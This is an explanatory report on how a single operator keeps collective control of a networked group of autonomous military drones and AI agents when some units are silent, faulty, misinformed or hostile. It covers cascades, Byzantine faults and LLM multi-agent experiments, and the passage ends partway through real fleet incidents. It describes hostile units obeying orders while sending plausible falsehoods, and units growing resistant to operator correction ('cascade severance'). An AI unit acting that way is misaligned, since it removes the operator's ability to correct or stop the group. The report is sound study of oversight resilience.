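# Keeping human control of networked autonomous military systems when some units fail or are compromised

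## The systems, their operators and the meaning of partial compromise

An uncrewed military vehicle has usually needed a person to steer it. In a networked autonomous system, one person directs several vehicles, which share a radio network and divide the work among themselves. The network can also include software agents that plan routes or sort sensor data. Each vehicle or software agent is a *unit*. All the units that coordinate over the shared network under one operator or command team make up the *group*, which much of the technical literature calls a *swarm*. The *operator* directs the group and can restrict or stop it, within a mission and limits that a superior, the *commander*, has set.

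*Partial compromise* means that some units, but not all, are silent, faulty, misinformed or under hostile influence. Most of the group still works, and the operator must keep control of it without knowing for certain which reports to believe.

The United States military is now paying for software that would let one person control many vehicles. In January 2026, according to Breaking Defense (2026), each vehicle had at least one trained operator, who was constantly at the remote controls for all but the most basic tasks. That month the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit opened a prize challenge, worth up to $100 million, for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. DIU (2026) describes it as a layer of software that translates a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for vehicles of any make. Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, whose Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is a co-sponsor,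 wants a human who "always maintains a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". That standard is hard to meet once some vehicles are sending false reports. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the department announced it had advanced the programme, which lets a single operator direct a mixed fleet across several domains. The department will publish the results only when the challenge ends, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well one person controls a fully working fleet, let alone one with failed units.

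Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September 2026 and set up an interim team, Project Agincourt, to prepare it (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command still needs legislation from Congress. A memo of 30 November calls for a commander to be nominated by 7 January 2027 and for the command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

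In a hypothetical mission, much smaller than anything these programmes have in view, twelve unarmed surveillance drones take off together to watch an area for two hours. One operator directs them from a single console. The drones share a radio network, and each carries a camera and a satellite-navigation receiver. Up to three may fail or come under hostile influence during the mission, and nobody tells the operator how many or which ones. Errors can cause harm even though the drones are unarmed. Verbruggen (2019) points out in *The Question of Swarms Control* that a group that only gathers intelligence can still supply the information behind a deadly attack, or cause an accident.

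### How one person commands a group

*Swarm Robotics*, a 2020 study by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, separates three things that are often lumped together as "control": the orders humans give, the route by which orders and tasks reach the units, and how the units carry them out together. The route largely determines what an operator can see and do. Routes fall into three basic types, though real designs mix several.

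The simplest arrangement gives every unit its own link to the operator. The console shows the position, camera picture and health report of each of the twelve drones, sent directly by that drone, and the operator can order any one of them to turn, climb or land. No drone relays another's orders, so a faulty drone disrupts only its own channel. This arrangement requires bandwidth and attention, and one person can supervise only a limited number of units this way. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli call direct control of individual units in a swarm both impossible and counterproductive. To reduce the load, a controller unit inside the group can take a single order from the operator and issue separate instructions to the rest, much as an air traffic control centre does with pilots. Because an attack on that controller can cripple the whole group, designers can fix a line of succession, under which control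 passes to, say, the drone with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest, provided that drone has the equipment to lead.

In a hierarchy, the operator communicates with the group through leader units. Three of the twelve drones might lead, each passing orders to three followers. The operator sees the leaders directly but knows about the followers only through the leaders' reports. The operator might order a leader to "search the eastern half", and the leader would work out which drone flies where. The group needs fewer long-distance links, so it is less vulnerable to disrupted communications. Orders take longer to arrive as the group grows, so the arrangement suits small groups best. Risk is also concentrated in the leaders, because one that fails or falls under hostile influence can cut off or distort the operator's information about all four drones in its subgroup.

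The remaining arrangement has no leader. The operator broadcasts one order to the whole group, and the units settle among themselves who does what. They may hold an auction, in which each drone calculates how much time or battery power it would need to reach a sector and sends that figure to the others as a bid. The lowest bidder goes. Or they may exchange no messages and react to their neighbours' movements, as starlings do. The operator typically sees a summary (sectors covered, tasks under way) and gives similarly broad orders, such as a goal, a boundary, or a choice from a library of pre-programmed behaviours. Military planners have had to get used to this. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 tiny drones released from aircraft, it asked for a flight plan for each one. The drones worked out their own paths in flight, so planners needed "a box" of airspace instead,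 as Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recount.

A leaderless group has no single point of failure and can operate with limited communications. But Verbruggen notes that each unit decides on local information only, and that such groups are harder to predict than centralised ones. A library of fixed behaviours restores some predictability, until the mission produces a situation that nobody programmed for. When Ekelhof and Persi Paoli ranked the arrangements on resilience, predictability, speed, technical sophistication and the operator's influence, none was best on every criterion, and the designs that best survive the loss of units tended to be the ones an operator can influence least. The features that keep a group flying when units drop out also let it carry on without its operator. The ranking rests on interviews and expert discussion, not on measurements.

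### In the loop, on the loop, or neither

How much the operator decides during a mission is a separate choice. With a *human in the loop*, the system stops at a defined step and acts only after a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. CODE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, used the stricter form, with a human in the loop. Its vehicles sent recommended actions to a supervisor, who could approve them, reject them or direct the group to collect more data.

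Suppose the software on the twelve drones proposes that two of them leave their sectors to follow a truck. With the operator in the loop, the two stay until the operator agrees. With the operator on the loop, they go unless the operator objects. If the radio link fails, the operator can neither agree nor object, so the drones stay in the first case and leave in the second. An operator on the loop can supervise more units at once, but Verbruggen warns that this role breeds boredom, and that an operator who has to take over in an emergency first needs time to work out what state the system is in.

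Some weapons already fly with nobody in either position. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Ukrainian officers and forensic investigators cited in a New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), people programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, and once it was close, its onboard software picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall and exploded. Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). The drones had cameras and a commercial Nvidia minicomputer but no antennas, so no operator could have called them back.

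The evidence comes from one side in a war, but it is fairly specific. The investigators could read the drone's unencrypted terrain images and code, and Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs of two other wrecks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same reporting, adds that the drone flew with about five others and that none of them transmitted radio signals. The drones may therefore have been what Verbruggen calls a proto-swarm, in which several machines attack at once without coordinating, rather than a group in the sense used here.

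Ukraine also has a reported case of fully autonomous drones killing people, though the evidence is thinner. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 and qualifies its significance with "if confirmed". In the opinion article *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes that ten drones were involved and at least two combatants died. He also observes that when drones fly without a link, nobody can verify afterwards what they saw or targeted.

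### Four kinds of compromised unit

Those drones were designed to operate outside an operator's control. In a group that is meant to follow commands, an operator can lose control of a unit in four ways.

A *silent* unit stops sending and answering messages. For example, Drone 7 drops behind a ridge or its transmitter burns out, and its symbol on the console freezes.

A *malfunctioning* unit stays in contact but does its job badly or not at all. For example, a unit with a jammed camera mount might keep reporting its sector as covered while filming the same patch of ground.

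An *honestly misinformed* unit works as designed but on false data. If someone feeds drone 7 a counterfeit navigation signal, it will report a position two kilometres from where it is. It will still pass every self-test, because nothing on board is broken.

A *hostile* unit is under an adversary's influence. It may ignore orders, or obey them all and send the group plausible falsehoods.

All four occurred in a laboratory experiment with no military purpose. In *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wanted a robot swarm to supply trustworthy data to blockchains, and had twelve small wheeled robots agree on the colour of a marked landmark. In some of the 200 trials, they made up to four of the robots act as attackers. Some attackers reported the wrong landmark as the valuable one, and some sent no reports. Others blocked their neighbours' view and switched on blue lights, which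 gave properly working robots bad colour readings. Some of the ordinary robots also got stuck without any interference, because they had cheap obstacle sensors and wheel motors.

### Why a silent unit and a hostile one can look the same

An operator knows a distant unit only by its messages, its visible movements and what its neighbours report about it. If the operator asks drone 7 for its position and ten seconds pass without a reply, a ridge may be blocking the signal, the radio may have failed, or someone may be jamming the frequency. Someone may also have taken over the drone and be keeping it quiet while it listens to the group's traffic. The operator observes the same silence in every case. Waiting does not reveal the cause, because a broken radio stays silent and a hostile unit can stay silent for as long as that is useful. If drone 7 starts transmitting again after five minutes, it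 may have emerged from behind a ridge or it may have been captured.

In the experiment by Pacheco and colleagues, neighbours could not easily tell why a robot had abstained, because a robot that withholds its report on purpose and a robot stuck against an obstacle both contribute no report. It was no easier to tell whether a wrong report was deliberate. The robots rejected every colour proposal that began with an attacker's reading, but they also rejected two that began with poor readings from robots nobody had tampered with.

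A unit with a *Byzantine fault* may behave arbitrarily, including by sending different information to different units. Engineers use the term regardless of motive. The name comes from a computer science puzzle in which Byzantine generals must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. For example, drone 7 might report to drone 2 that it is covering the northern sector and to drone 9 that it has left. Drone 2 stays away, and drone 9 sets off to fill the gap. The two now have conflicting information about the group, each from a message that looked normal.

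A design that withstands arbitrary behaviour also withstands silence, breakdown and bad data, because these are milder cases of it. It therefore works without anyone first diagnosing what is wrong with a drone. Pacheco and colleagues use "Byzantine" for both faults and attacks, and their system treats the two identically. This protection requires extra messages and time, and it works only while the faulty or compromised units stay within a fixed share of the group. Their experiment tested whether the robots avoided agreeing on something false and whether they reached agreement in a reasonable time. Passing both tests doesn't ensure that an operator keeps control, because the drones could all agree correctly about a task the operator is trying to cancel.

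### Control of the group as a whole

*Collective control* is the operator's ability to redirect, restrict or stop the group as a whole in time, including when some units do not obey. An operator can control every unit individually and still lack collective control, even when all the units are healthy.

Suppose a rescue helicopter needs to cross the northern sector in five minutes, and the twelve drones share out their sectors by auction. The operator orders drone 4 out of the north, and it leaves at once. The allocation software registers an uncovered sector, holds an auction and sends drone 7. The operator orders drone 7 out, it leaves just as promptly, and the software sends drone 9. Every drone has obeyed every order it received, yet the sector is never empty. The operator needs to give the whole group an order that removes the northern sector from the shared task list. Even then, a single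 compromised drone can bring others back into the sector if it keeps advertising the sector as uncovered and they accept the task from it.

A milder version of the same gap appeared in work for a 2017 contest between the US service academies. Georgia Tech's *Student Teams Compete in Service Academies Swarm Challenge* (2017) describes a tactic called Greedy Shooter, in which each aircraft finds the nearest enemy and chases it. Since the aircraft do not collaborate, several may chase the same opponent. In simulation the tactic succeeded half the time, although every aircraft followed its rule. In an alternative algorithm, the aircraft negotiated which target each would take.

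Designers can patch a case like that once they have seen it, but predicting the next one is harder. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method that explains how the rules inside individual units produce the behaviour of the group. Checking the drones one at a time will therefore not establish that the operator controls the twelve as a group.

An operator can keep collective control of twelve drones even when some are *severed*, meaning that they no longer respond correctly to the operator, whatever the cause. With three drones severed in flight, the operator still has collective control if the other nine change course on command, the three cannot draw the nine back to their old course, and the three default to a harmless behaviour set before launch, such as returning to base.

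## How one unit's failure spreads through a group

If three of the twelve drones drop out and the other nine still respond to commands, the operator has lost a quarter of the group. The loss can grow through a *cascade*, a sequence in which one unit's failure causes others to fail or to leave the operator's control. A failed drone may leave behind work that exhausts its neighbours, pass them false data, physically hold them back, or set off defensive reactions in their software, such as mutual suspicion. Several drones can also fail together from a shared cause, which looks much like a cascade from the console even though no failure has spread. The evidence for these routes is uneven. Roboticists have filmed one of them in a laboratory, but mutual suspicion is still a conjecture.

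### Work shifted onto the surviving units

A group that shares out its tasks will also share out those of a failed unit. *HiveMind* (2020), which describes a platform for coordinating drone swarms, gives a typical procedure. Every drone signals the controller once a second. If a drone is silent for more than three seconds, the controller treats it as failed, divides the rest of its search area equally among neighbours with enough battery, and sends them new routes. In the paper's example, three to eight drones receive extra work, depending on which one failed. If the silent drone makes contact before the others start on its area, the controller cancels the change.

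The neighbours must now fly further on the same batteries, and whether they can do so depends on how much spare capacity they had. Suppose each of the twelve drones does one share of the work and can manage at most 1.2 shares. If two fail, the other ten carry 1.2 shares each, which is their limit. If a third fails, the remaining nine must carry 1.33 shares each, so all nine are overloaded. For the group to survive the loss of three, each drone needs a third more capacity than it normally uses.

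That sum assumes the software spreads the work over the whole group. If it gives a failed drone's area only to the three nearest neighbours, each of them needs the same 33% in reserve after a single failure. With only 20%, they run down their batteries and return to base, and the software then has four areas to reassign.

The simplest case is several drones lifting a load together. *Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems* (2026) gives an example with four drones. If each can lift only a quarter of the load, losing one ends the transport, but if each can lift 35%, the remaining three can lift 105% and continue the transport.

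Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002), worked out what happens in a large network. They imagined that every pair of nodes exchanges one message per time step along the shortest route. A node's load, L, is the number of these routes that pass through it. Its capacity, C, is its starting load plus a margin:

C = (1 + α) × L

α is the spare capacity, so α = 0.2 means 20%. When a node fails, messages that used to pass through it take other routes, which raises the load on some other nodes. Any node whose load exceeds its capacity also fails, and the messages shift again. The cascade ends when every remaining node is within its capacity.

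Motter and Lai simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had far more links than the rest. With 20% spare capacity, removing the single most heavily loaded node shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Removing a node at random rarely did much damage, because most nodes carried little traffic. When every node had exactly three links, no cascade followed even with spare capacity as low as 5%, so the danger depends on how unevenly links are distributed as well as on how little spare capacity there is.

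A drone group with leader units is uneven in this way. If three leaders each relay orders to three followers and one leader fails, the other two must serve all nine followers, which raises their average load by half. A leaderless group spreads its traffic more evenly, so it should be safer in this respect. The model's percentages can't be assumed to hold for twelve drones, though, because the model describes thousands of nodes and shortest-route traffic, and a drone's limits also include battery and flying time.

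*Threshold for the Outbreak of Cascading Failures in Degree-degree Uncorrelated Networks* (2015) uses a variant closer to a task hand-over, in which a failed node passes a fixed extra load to each working neighbour, so damage moves from neighbour to neighbour. In Motter and Lai's version, damage can jump to nodes that are not neighbours of the failed one. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) gives an example, with 50% spare capacity, in which the cascade is strongly nonlocal. An operator who watches only the units next to the failed one could therefore miss the next failure.

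The outcome was milder in a recent simulation, *Reliability- and Connectivity-Constrained Age-of-Information Optimization for UAV Swarm IoT Data Collection* (2026), in which four drones gather data from clusters of ground sensors and one drone is removed halfway through a run of 100 time steps. The average age of the data rises from 2.93 to 3.82, or about 30%. The three remaining drones take over the lost drone's clusters, no cluster goes unvisited long enough to exceed the limit for neglect, and no cascade follows. However, the planning software registered the loss at once and stopped assigning work to the missing drone. An operator can't count on this when units are partially compromised, because a unit that still reports as available but does nothing keeps its share of the work.

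Spare capacity also has to be able to do the failed unit's job. *Robustness of double-layer group-dependent combat network with cascading failure* (2022) models a military network with two layers, in which communication load can spread across the whole network but functional load can move only between nodes of the same type. Likewise, if only two of the twelve drones carried thermal cameras, losing one would double the work of the other, even if the remaining ten were idle.

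### Two networks that depend on each other

Drones that coordinate by radio depend on their network to stay in position, and the network depends on drones being in position to relay its messages. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) analyses this kind of mutual dependence. It models two networks, A and B, in which each node in A is paired with one node in B. If either node in a pair fails, so does the other.

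The analysis starts by removing some nodes from network A, which causes their partners in network B to fail. B then breaks into pieces, and the nodes outside its largest piece stop working. Their partners in A also fail, which breaks up A further. Failures go back and forth until no more nodes fail or no large piece remains.

Networks that depend on each other can take much less damage than a single network. If nodes have four links on average, a single random network keeps a large connected core until about 75% of its nodes have failed at random. Two such networks that depend on each other lose theirs at about 39%. A single network shrinks steadily towards the breaking point, whereas the coupled pair can look serviceable through many rounds of failure and then collapse suddenly. This would be a problem for an operator who relies on a gradual decline as a warning.

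*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010), a review of this work, reports that the collapse becomes gradual again when enough nodes can function without a partner. Its example is a communications server with an emergency power supply. For a drone, the equivalent might be a stored route and onboard navigation that let it stay in place while the radio is down.

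Buldyrev and colleagues illustrated their model with the blackout that hit much of Italy on 28 September 2003, when failures spread back and forth between power stations and the communication network that controlled them. They used the real locations of stations and servers, but assumed that each server drew its power from the nearest station. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) later applied a different analysis to Italy's real network and found it robust to total failure but very vulnerable in parts. The back-and-forth mechanism is well established, but the sharp thresholds hold for very large random networks whose nodes depend completely on their partners, and a group of a dozen drones meets neither condition.

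### Why a half-working robot did more harm than a dead one

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2013), Bjerknes and Winfield used real robots to test physical interference. Ten small wheeled robots had to travel together to an infrared beacon. Each robot flashed an infrared signal and steered away from anything too close. After 2.5 seconds without having to avoid anything, it turned back towards the centre of the flock, which it estimated from the other robots' flashes. Robots with a clear view of the beacon kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots whose view was blocked, and this difference made the whole flock drift towards the beacon. No robot could find the beacon alone, and the method needed at least five robots to work.

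The researchers then made robots fail in two ways. A dead robot lost all its functions, while a half-working robot lost its motors but kept sensing and flashing. They ran ten trials of each and measured the time from the failure until the last of the flock had got away from the failed robot.

| Failure | Mean time to get away |
|---|---|
| Baseline (a failed robot that does not slow the flock) | 328 seconds |
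| One dead robot | 387 seconds |
| Two dead robots | 453 seconds |
| One half-working robot | 879 seconds |
| Two half-working robots | 1,279 seconds; the flock reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 trials |

A dead robot gave off no signal, so its neighbours treated it as an obstacle, steered round it and moved on. The half-working robot kept flashing, so the others still included it when they estimated the centre of the flock. Each time they drew ahead, their own rules turned them back towards it. Bjerknes and Winfield call this anchoring. The flock escaped only when its drift towards the beacon overcame this pull, and healthy robots sometimes stayed circling the broken one. With two half-working robots, as many as three healthy ones remained behind even in successful trials.

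Times varied widely between trials, so the 59-second difference between the baseline and the runs with one dead robot could easily be chance. But the difference between runs with a dead robot and runs with a half-working one is more than eight times as large.

Anchoring depends on how the units steer. A drone stuck in a hover with its radio working would hold back neighbours that position themselves relative to one another. It might block the path of drones that fly to fixed coordinates in separate sectors, but it would not otherwise hold them back. *Proactive—reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which faulty robots obstructed the rest, and having more robots made the obstruction worse. Partial failure can have ordinary causes. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) gives the example of debris that builds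 up on a motor, and a robot with that fault may work poorly for some time before it stops.

Bjerknes and Winfield also questioned whether a bigger swarm is a safer one. In their system, larger flocks moved more slowly and covered more ground, so the time needed to leave a half-working robot behind grew by about 88 seconds per robot, reaching nearly an hour for a flock of 40. If each robot runs for eight hours on average before failing, between four and five of the 40 will fail within that hour. Based on their ten-robot trials, the researchers assumed that a flock can cope while no more than a tenth of its members have failed, or four in a flock of 40. The flock therefore has only about an even chance of getting clear before too many others break down. Tripling the robots' average running time to 24 hours raises the largest flock size that is 90% reliable from 20 robots to 70. These figures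 are extrapolated from trials with ten robots and apply to one algorithm, but the experiment refutes the common assumption that any swarm becomes more robust as it grows.

### False information passed between units

A unit can mislead its neighbours through faulty data. Oğuz and colleagues describe a robot whose satellite-navigation signal fades in and out among obstacles. Its position errors enter the estimates that its neighbours compute and share, and the group's coordination deteriorates even though no unit reports a fault.

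Some recent experiments on how false information spreads use software agents built on language models, which a group might use to plan routes or summarise sensor reports. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains why false claims spread easily among such agents. Each agent treats other agents' output as a premise for its own work. Repetition by several agents then looks like confirmation, and unchecked claims go into shared memory, where other agents retrieve them later. If drone 7 wrongly reports a bridge as closed, a planning agent may write the closure into its route plan, and a second agent may then cite the report and the plan as separate sources.

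Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, introduced a harmless codeword into a group of five agents and tracked its spread over five rounds of messages. It reached all the agents when one hub handled the traffic, 98% when the agents were densely connected without a hub, 92% in a layered chain, and 82% in a layered network with some sideways links. The chance of the codeword passing across any one link was much lower in the dense network (an estimated 37%) than in the chain (92%). It still reached nearly every agent in the dense network because each heard it from several others. Agents that took up the codeword almost never dropped it. Agents have little reason to doubt a codeword, so the experiment is better evidence of how far information can spread than of how readily agents accept a claim that conflicts with their own evidence.

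Errors can also shrink as they pass from one agent to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed answers along chains of agents that drew on three different models. In chains of three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy also slipped, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents had removed some correct material along with the errors. Each agent could check the previous agent's answer against the original question, which a drone that receives only a neighbour's conclusion can't do.

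How much a faulty member harms the group depends heavily on the shape of the network, but the results of two large experiments appear to conflict on which shape is best. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, placed one faulty agent in each of six systems of two to five agents, running on the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts. Average scores, out of 100, fell by 5.5 in hierarchies, 10.5 in flat groups whose members all talked to each other, and 23.7 in chains. Scores fell most in programming, because a small error can stop a program from working.

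*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that hierarchies were about as fragile as chains when messages between agents arrived late, incomplete, out of date or altered, or did not arrive. The agents themselves worked properly. The study included more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks. Under these faults, a chain of four agents (planner, worker, verifier and decision-maker) completed 3.3% of the tasks, and a hierarchy of a supervisor and a worker completed 3.2%. Adding a direct link from the worker to the decision-maker raised the chain's completion rate to 53.0%.

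The two studies tested very different hierarchies. In Huang and colleagues' version, several agents worked on the same problem and a judge compared their answers, while in Zhou and colleagues' version, a single worker sent evidence to a single supervisor, who had nothing to compare it with. Both results fit a simpler rule, that a group tolerates a fault if the same information can arrive by a second route. Zhou and colleagues' figures support this, since the extra link made almost no difference when the fault struck early in the task, before the worker had produced any evidence to send. Their 53% also overstates the design's benefit, because five of the six types of fault struck the one handover that the extra link bypassed, and the link always carried an undamaged copy.

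More connections therefore help when they bring independent information. *ResMAS* (2026) tested 30 randomly drawn networks of agents and reports that resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links. But the codeword experiment shows that links can also carry an error to the whole group.

The failures in Zhou and colleagues' study also differed in how visible they were. When the final handover of evidence never arrived, every resulting failure was noticed at the time. But when a message arrived with part of its content missing, 76.2% of the resulting failures gave no immediate warning, because the receiving agent accepted the incomplete message and continued. The half-working robots caused trouble for much the same reason, since their neighbours kept treating them as fully working.

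Groups that must agree before they act can also stall. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked eight properly working agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50 and added between one and four faulty ones. The groups mostly ran out of time without agreeing, and seldom settled on a wrong number. Even without faulty agents, only 41.6% of runs with groups of four to sixteen ended in a valid agreement, and larger groups did worse. An operator would notice a stalled group sooner than one that had agreed on something false. But if drones have to agree on an order before carrying it out, an order to return home can stall too.

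Under Byzantine faults, a procedure for reaching exact agreement is guaranteed to exist only if fewer than a third of the units are faulty, so a group of twelve drones can tolerate three faulty units but not four. This guarantee doesn't help if the units don't follow the procedure. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) gave the same kind of task to 15 working agents and two faulty ones, well inside the limit. The group agreed in 0% to 80% of trials, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the model's output. It agreed in every trial when the two highest and two lowest numbers sent to each agent were removed first. However, there were only ten trials per setting, and the faulty agents pushed towards extreme values, which this filter removes.

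Berdoz and colleagues, like Anand and Pappas, used small models (3 to 14 billion parameters), and today's best models would probably agree more often. Better models may do less for the problem that Zhou and colleagues studied, because a model can't use evidence that never reaches it. Switching between the three models tested there fixed at most 4.5% of the failed runs, while adding the second route fixed 19% to 27%.

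### Several units failing for one reason

In a *common-cause failure*, several units fail together because they depend on the same link, software version, model or data source. A faulty map update could send all twelve drones to the wrong river bend within the same minute, even though no drone affected another.

Reliability calculations often leave this out. Bjerknes and Winfield's model, for example, treats each robot's breakdown as independent of the others'. Suppose each of the twelve drones has a 5% chance of failing during the mission, and the group can cope with three failures. If the failures are independent, the chance of four or more is about 0.2%. If there is also a 1% chance that a flaw in the shared navigation software disables all twelve, the chance of four or more failures rises to about 1.2%. Most of that risk comes from the shared flaw, so adding more drones with the same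 software would hardly reduce it.

Shared faults also defeat protections that work against a single bad unit. Zhou and colleagues tested a mechanism that recovered lost evidence from elsewhere in the group. It worked as long as one route remained undamaged, but failed when the same fault reached every route. A filter that discards extreme values has a similar weakness. If nine drones take a wrong position from the same corrupted map and three report the correct one, the nine are the majority, so the filter discards the correct reports.

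Timing can help an operator tell a cascade from a shared cause. A cascade takes time to develop and often follows the links between units, while a shared cause tends to affect units at about the same time, whether or not they communicate. These signs are imperfect because overload can jump across a network, and a software flaw may appear only when a drone reaches a certain place. The distinction matters because cutting off the first unit to fail can stop a cascade but won't fix a flaw the other units already have. The experiments described so far disabled chosen units or messages, so they can't show how often a shared cause disables many units at once. Records of real fleets are a better guide to that.

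### Mutual suspicion

Designers may program units to protect themselves from a neighbour that behaves oddly. A drone's software might discard the neighbour's messages, keep a greater distance from it, or require extra confirmation before accepting an order that the neighbour relayed. Each precaution is sensible by itself, but together they could make a healthy drone look odd to the next one.

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) calls this *cascade severance*. One compromised unit behaves abnormally, and its neighbours respond defensively. This makes them more resistant to correction, so they look abnormal too, and their own neighbours respond in the same way. The operator could lose control of the whole group even though each unit responded reasonably to what it observed. In the twelve-drone mission, drone 7 might report a false position, and drone 3 might respond by ignoring drone 7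 and swinging wide. Drone 4 would then detect that drone 3 had left its track and stopped passing on messages, and would start to ignore drone 3.

Sahoo offers no data for this feedback loop, and the loop never starts in the paper's invented scenario. Three of the scenario's eight surveillance drones accept false sensor data, and one of those three only partly obeys the operator's correction. Coherence, measured as the fraction of drones that respond and behave consistently, still stays at 1.0 throughout.

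There is some evidence for parts of Sahoo's hypothesis. Shefi and colleagues, who study robot swarms, point out that a robot judges its neighbours' speed relative to its own estimated motion, and that this estimate is highly prone to error. A healthy robot could therefore classify a healthy neighbour as faulty, even without an attacker. In experiments by Berdoz and colleagues, a warning was enough to impair cooperation. When the instructions to the larger of their two models mentioned that some agents might be malicious, groups with no malicious members reached valid agreement in 59.1% of runs, compared with 75.4% when the instructions did not mention it. The warned groups also took about twice as long. But every agent had received the same warning from the start, so the result doesn't show one agent's caution making another cautious, a step the hypothesis requires.

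### When suspicion would die out and when it would spread

A short calculation shows what that step would have to look like. Suppose each suspicious unit can affect four neighbours and has a 20% chance of passing suspicion on to each. It produces 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 new cases on average. Those produce 0.64 more, then 0.51, and so on. In a large group the total, including the first unit, comes to

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

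About five units are affected on average before the suspicion dies out. At 30%, each case produces an average of 1.2 new ones, so the number of new cases tends to grow with each step and suspicion can spread through the group. About six outbreaks in ten would still die out, because the first few units may happen to pass nothing on. The dividing line is 25%, where each case produces an average of one more.

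The calculation assumes that every affected unit has four neighbours that suspicion has not yet reached. This is roughly true in a large random network with an average of four links per unit, because units with many links are also more likely to be reached. If every unit has exactly four neighbours, one of them is the unit that passed the suspicion on, so only three are new. Each later case then produces 0.6 new ones at 20% and 0.9 at 30%, so the spread dies out in both cases, after affecting an average of about 3 units at 20% and 13 at 30%. The dividing line rises to 33%. Drones that fly near each other also tend to share neighbours, which slows the spread further, and a group of twelve soon runs out of unaffected units.

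Other assumptions have the opposite effect and make the calculation underestimate the spread. It gives every link the same chance of passing on suspicion and treats the links as independent. But a drone with two neighbours behaving oddly might react far more readily than a drone with one, and suspicion would then spread faster as more drones became suspicious.

It also allows each unit only one chance to affect its neighbours, whereas a unit that stays suspicious can affect them in every round. Xie and colleagues derived a condition for this case in their work on errors among software agents. If every unit has four neighbours, an outbreak grows at first when four times the chance of passing it on per round exceeds the share of affected units that return to normal per round. When every unit recovers after one round, the threshold is again 25%. When only half recover in each round, it drops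 to 12.5%, so the 20% that looked harmless is enough for suspicion to spread. How quickly units return to normal therefore matters as much as how easily they become suspicious, and Sahoo gives no figure for either.

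## Group failures recorded in real fleets

Real fleets have several times lost many units within minutes, and six cases left enough evidence to trace what happened. Three involve the US military: an outage that cut contact with drone boats, a collision between two such boats, and the 2003 Patriot missile launches that shot down two friendly aircraft. The other three, a drone show in Melbourne and robotaxi stoppages in Wuhan and San Francisco, are civilian analogues. Nobody was attacking those fleets, and their vehicles did not divide a mission among themselves. But civilian investigators and city officials publish details that armed forces usually keep secret.

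### Drone boats that shared one satellite link

In August 2025 the US Navy was testing about two dozen uncrewed boats off California when Starlink, the commercial satellite network that connected them to their operators, went down worldwide. The outage alone was enough to cut the operators off from all the boats. Jeans (2026), in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, reports from internal Navy documents that the boats bobbed in the water and operations stopped for almost an hour.

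The Navy had already had trouble with Starlink in April 2025, when the link struggled to carry all the data needed to control several boats and flying drones at once during tests. In a safety report on those tests, the Navy wrote that "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load", and also blamed radios and a network system from two other suppliers. The size of the group was part of the problem, because each added vehicle left less capacity for the rest. Connections also dropped intermittently in the weeks before the global outage in August, for reasons that were not immediately clear.

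The Navy has announced no change as a result. The Pentagon's chief information officer told Jeans that the department uses "multiple, robust, resilient systems", but no second system kept the August test going. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, argues that a cheap service available almost everywhere is worth the risk of an occasional outage. That is reasonable for a single boat, but in a group every boat may drop out at the same moment, possibly when the operator most needs them.

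### Robotaxis that stopped together in Wuhan

A larger stoppage in China may have had a similar cause. On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in traffic lanes in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and went to the scene with Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer put the number of cars at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

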